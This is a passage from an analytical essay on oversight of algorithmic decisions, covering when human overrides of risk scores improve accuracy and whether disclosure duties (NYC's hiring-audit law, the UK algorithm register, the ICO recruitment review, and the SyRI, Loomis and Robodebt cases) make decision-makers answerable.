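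A manager who fears scrutiny makes this worse, because the adviser will be held responsible if she wrongly overrides the system but can blame the system if she accepts a wrong category.

### When an override helps

For a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects a mistake or causes one. If a person makes n overrides and the system was wrong in a share q of those cases, the number of correct decisions changes by

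$$n q - n(1-q) = n(2q - 1)$$

Overrides therefore increase accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose it is right for 80% of all patients. A doctor who overrides it for 100 patients at random will correct about 20 mistakes and cause about 80. To improve accuracy, she has to pick out cases in which the system is far less reliable than usual, and she normally needs information the system lacks to do so.

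Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues that fits this. Experts in supply-chain companies made some large changes and many small ones to an algorithm's forecasts. The large changes reduced the errors, but the small ones did not help. An expert who knows about a coming sales promotion has a reason to make a large change, whereas small changes may just be tinkering.

The limits that worked so well in the experiments prevent large mistakes by people who know no more than the model, but they also block the large corrections that are most likely to help. If the hospital's doctors could change a score by only 1 point, a patient with 5 points who had refused intensive treatment would still have 4 points and be flagged. The hospital could instead let doctors override the flag completely if they name a fact that the score leaves out or an input that is wrong. Having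 to write a report might discourage doctors from doing this, so the hospital could give them a short list of common reasons to tick, which would take less time.

The hospital can also check whether the overrides help. Doctors learn little about whether patients needed closer monitoring once they have moved them to it, but flagged patients left on the ward get the usual care, so their outcomes are useful feedback. Under card A, 70 of the 200 flagged patients (35%) got worse. If the hospital considers a missed patient as bad as five false alarms, moving a patient is worthwhile when his risk is above 1/6, or about 17%. The doctors' overrides are good if fewer than about 17% of the flagged patients they leave on the ward get worse. If the figure is close to 35%, the doctors are doing no better than if they chose which flagged patients to leave there at random.

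The hospital should leave out patients who refused to move, because respecting their wishes was right even if they got worse. It would also need to combine many doctors' results or wait a long time, since one doctor may override only a few flags a month. Judging by the bail study, pooled results could hide a few doctors whose overrides are excellent. But the hospital could compare overrides by reason instead of by doctor. If patients do well when a doctor overrides because of a faulty measurement but badly when she ticks "clinical impression", the hospital can tell the doctors.

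## Do disclosure duties make decision-makers answerable?

A hospital can use its records of overrides to question its own doctors, but patients, inspectors and courts learn only what it discloses. A duty to disclose makes decision-makers answerable only if organisations accept that it applies to them and publish what it requires. The people affected must also be able to use what they learn, and someone must be able to impose consequences. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from hiring, credit and welfare.

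### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit and to notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

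These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not use such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. One employer said it had changed its practice and chosen not to use such software for jobs in New York City.

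*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits in a search that ran until November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had audits that the search could find. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though such software doesn't always score or rank them.

Some published audits were nearly worthless. A few used random scores for made-up applicants, so they didn't measure how the real software treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer's audit may include very few or none of its own applicants.

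The audits' main measure is the impact ratio, and US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios (2.3%) in the first study were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because each of the 13 distinct reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of 2.3%, about half of all sets of 30 would contain at least one.

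Missing data are a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8. Another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If they are all women and the software rejects them all, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 150 and the ratio is 0.53. If it selects them all, the ratio is 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

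Employers with poor results may also find it less risky to break the disclosure law than to obey it, because applicants or regulators could use a low ratio against them in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cite a related study in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### Why the city rarely found violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75%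 never reached the agency.

The agency received very few complaints in the two years the Comptroller examined, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Many complaints may not have reached the agency, and applicants who never see a notice don't know they have anything to complain about, so the low count doesn't show that applicants were satisfied. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025.

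The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can be forceful when it has evidence. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the agency's $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, reached in September 2026. That month, the agency also announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. If it uses these staff to check employers' claims that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them, it would address the law's main weakness.

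### The UK register

UK central government has published more consistently. Departments and many of their associated bodies must describe their algorithmic tools in a public register, using a standard form. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reported 36 new records over a few months, 26 from central government. According to *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), departments met an end-of-2025 deadline to publish records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025, and the register had reached 125 records. An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives 136 records from 73 public bodies.

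Departments identify their own tools, so, as in New York, outsiders cannot tell what share of the tools the records cover. The deadline also did not apply to the departments' associated bodies. Not every record concerns a decision about people. For example, one describes the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the government evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a poor measure of accountability, because a record that accurately describes a bad tool should reduce trust. A more useful measure would be how often people questioned a tool after reading its record, and whether the department then changed the tool.

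Publication can also become a formality. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or uninformative.

### When employers call it support

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that employers often misjudge whether the rules on automated decisions apply to them. For *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, the ICO collected evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that volunteered to take part. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concludes in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

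In one of the chapter's case studies, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every rating, but reads the green applications first, looks at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same process may get a genuinely human decision.

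The ICO describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each one for five minutes would take 833 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one person. Employers buy screening software to avoid that work, and they have the least reason to read applications from the candidates it rates lowest.

Because the employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, they hadn't put the required safeguards in place or told candidates enough about how the software worked. ICO's *Key findings* notes that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. But a candidate who thinks a manager read her application has no reason to say the software made a mistake.

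The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or an investigation, and it did not study outcomes for candidates. Because it covered about 30 volunteers, we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is among all employers. Companies that agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than most, in which case the problem would be worse elsewhere.

The ICO doesn't treat software as making a decision when it filters out people who answer "no" to a question such as whether they have the right to work in the UK, because the software only enforces a fixed rule. A points score also applies a fixed rule, although it evaluates several facts about a person. An employer could therefore try to avoid the safeguards by turning a score into a series of yes-or-no questions.

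### What people can do with a reason

A notice is useful to the person affected if it helps her correct a mistake or contest the decision, and the New York notices rarely helped with either. Wright and colleagues found no audit report that explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the software used. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require employers to offer one. Audits compare whole groups, so they don't explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

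Some of the best evidence that individuals can correct errors comes from US credit reports. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it to the applicant, who can then get a free copy and dispute its contents. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their reports with a researcher's help. About one in five got at least one error corrected. About one in 20 saw a credit score change by more than 25 points, which can affect whether someone gets a loan and at what interest rate.

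The study shows that people can find errors if they see their records and have a right to dispute them. It doesn't show how many would do so after a refusal, because the participants had expert help and had not necessarily been refused anything. It also doesn't show that the notices of reasons work, since an applicant can't tell from a reason such as "length of residence" whether the lender has the wrong address on file. Disputes of this kind can correct a borrower's data, for example by removing an old debt from his report, but they can't change how the lender's model counts debts.

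Evidence on explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consists mostly of individual cases. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, won in court in 2019 but still had no adequate explanation more than five years later. Drivers from the UK and Portugal did better against Uber, whose European company is based in the Netherlands. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had dismissed drivers automatically, with little more than symbolic human involvement, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. When Uber didn't fully comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The same law applied in both disputes, but the Dutch order carried a daily penalty and an organisation supported the drivers. Cases that reach court are unusual, so we can't use them to estimate how often a GDPR explanation changes a decision.

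### SyRI, Loomis and Robodebt

In three well-known cases, people took a government's use of an algorithm to court, with very different results.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined records from several agencies and picked out people for investigation. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. Civil society groups sued, and the government gave the court no information to verify its account of the system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government didn't appeal.

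In 2013, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a score from COMPAS, a tool whose formula the company kept secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in 2016 that he could check the answers and records used to produce it. Checking them would have helped if a clerk had mistyped his age, but not if the formula gave his age too much weight. The court also required written warnings for judges, including that the formula was secret and that no study had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. It didn't require anyone to find out whether the warnings changed any sentences.

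These two cases differ largely in whose argument the secrecy weakened. The Dutch government had to justify intruding on many people's private lives, and withholding information made that harder. In the other case, Loomis had to show that his own sentence was unfair, without information that the company kept secret. A duty to disclose could work like the Dutch ruling if an organisation that withheld information had to prove that its decision was right.

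Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people received debt notices, so they at least knew about the decision. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she claimed benefits. She can see that this is wrong, but she has to find payslips that may be several years old to prove it.

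Routine review corrected some of these debts without stopping the scheme. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't routinely publish these rulings. The government didn't appeal against them, but it kept using the same method on everyone else. The national ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 but did not decide whether it was lawful.

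The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case that a recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought in the Federal Court. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, which could compel officials to testify and produce documents, reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was unlawful without new legislation.

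The debt notices gave the result of the calculation, but the most important document was internal legal advice that no recipient could have requested without knowing it existed. The tribunal could cancel a debt but had no power over the scheme. The royal commission fits Bovens's description of accountability much better because it could make officials explain themselves in public, although by then the scheme had been over for more than three years. All three cases are famous because people fought them to the end, so they don't show how often disclosure works without a lawsuit.

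### Gaming, trade secrets and paperwork

People sometimes game a system once they know how it works, as opponents of disclosure warn. Being an authorised user of someone else's card could raise a person's Fair Isaac credit score, so companies began to sell places on strangers' accounts. In 2007 Fair Isaac announced a change to its score to stop them. However, lenders have for decades had to give US applicants reasons for their decisions, and they still rely on credit scores, so this amount of disclosure evidently hasn't made scoring useless.

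The risk of gaming depends on whether people can change an input without changing what it stands for. A borrower who pays off his debts after learning that they lowered his score becomes less likely to default, but one who buys a place on a stranger's account only raises his score. In the SyRI case, the government asked the court to accept that disclosure would cause gaming without letting the court examine the indicators. The government could have shown the court which indicators were easy to fake and published the others.

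*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows UK officials to withhold information that would make a tool easier to game, prejudice law enforcement or harm someone's commercial interests. The UK register still includes a tool that decides which garages inspectors should visit first, so an agency can disclose that it uses such a tool and explain its purpose. However, a department can also use these exemptions to hide a fault.

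Auditors' accounts suggest that companies in New York withhold their audits because they fear discrimination claims. Trade secrets are a weak explanation, since the audits contain selection rates, not formulas, and a competitor could hardly copy a model from them. Companies have a stronger trade secret argument against disclosing the full list of weights, but a regulator or a judge can examine those in confidence, as the EU court requires.

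The New York studies showed how much work the paperwork made for readers, though neither measured what it cost employers. Students looked through an average of 17 to 19 pages of a website and did not always find what they wanted. Gerchick and colleagues needed six people and hundreds of hours to collect and analyse the audits. They recommend that employers submit audits in a standard format to a public register and keep the old ones available. This would make the audits far easier to use at little extra cost to employers, who already have to produce them.

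### Comparing errors before and after

Counting notices can't show whether a disclosure duty makes decisions better, and neither can counting complaints. Suppose a welfare office refuses 10,000 claims a year, and a new law then requires it to explain each refusal:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 800 | 600 |
| Refusals that people challenge | 300 | 240 |
| Wrong refusals that the office corrects | 120 | 150 |
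| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 680 | 450 |

Challenges fall by a fifth, while the office makes fewer mistakes and corrects more of those it makes. The office may have become more careful because it had to write down its reasons, and people with weak cases may have realised that they would lose. The fall in challenges therefore need not mean that the explanations discouraged people.

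The office's records contain the data for only the second and third rows. To fill in the first row, independent caseworkers would have to decide a random sample of the refused claims again, without knowing the original decision or its year. Detecting a drop in the error rate from 8% to 6% with 80% probability would take about 2,550 claims from each year. This is expensive, but a government that imposes the duty on every welfare office could afford to do it in a few of them.

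A before-and-after comparison could still mislead if the office bought better software in the same year. Offices that the law doesn't yet cover would provide a check, since new software or a change in the economy should affect them too. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices about hiring software, but not the audits that New York City requires. Neighbouring states without such a law could serve as a comparison. Illinois already requires employers to notify people about AI in employment decisions, and also forbids them to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Comparing Connecticut with Illinois could help show whether notices work better when they are tied to an enforceable ban, though the states differ in other ways too.

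A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. An agency could send one group the usual refusal letter and a second group a letter that also lists the facts behind the decision and what would have changed it. A third group could get the fuller letter and the phone number of an adviser who can reopen the case. If only the third group gets more mistakes corrected, the agency should spend its money on advisers rather than on longer letters.
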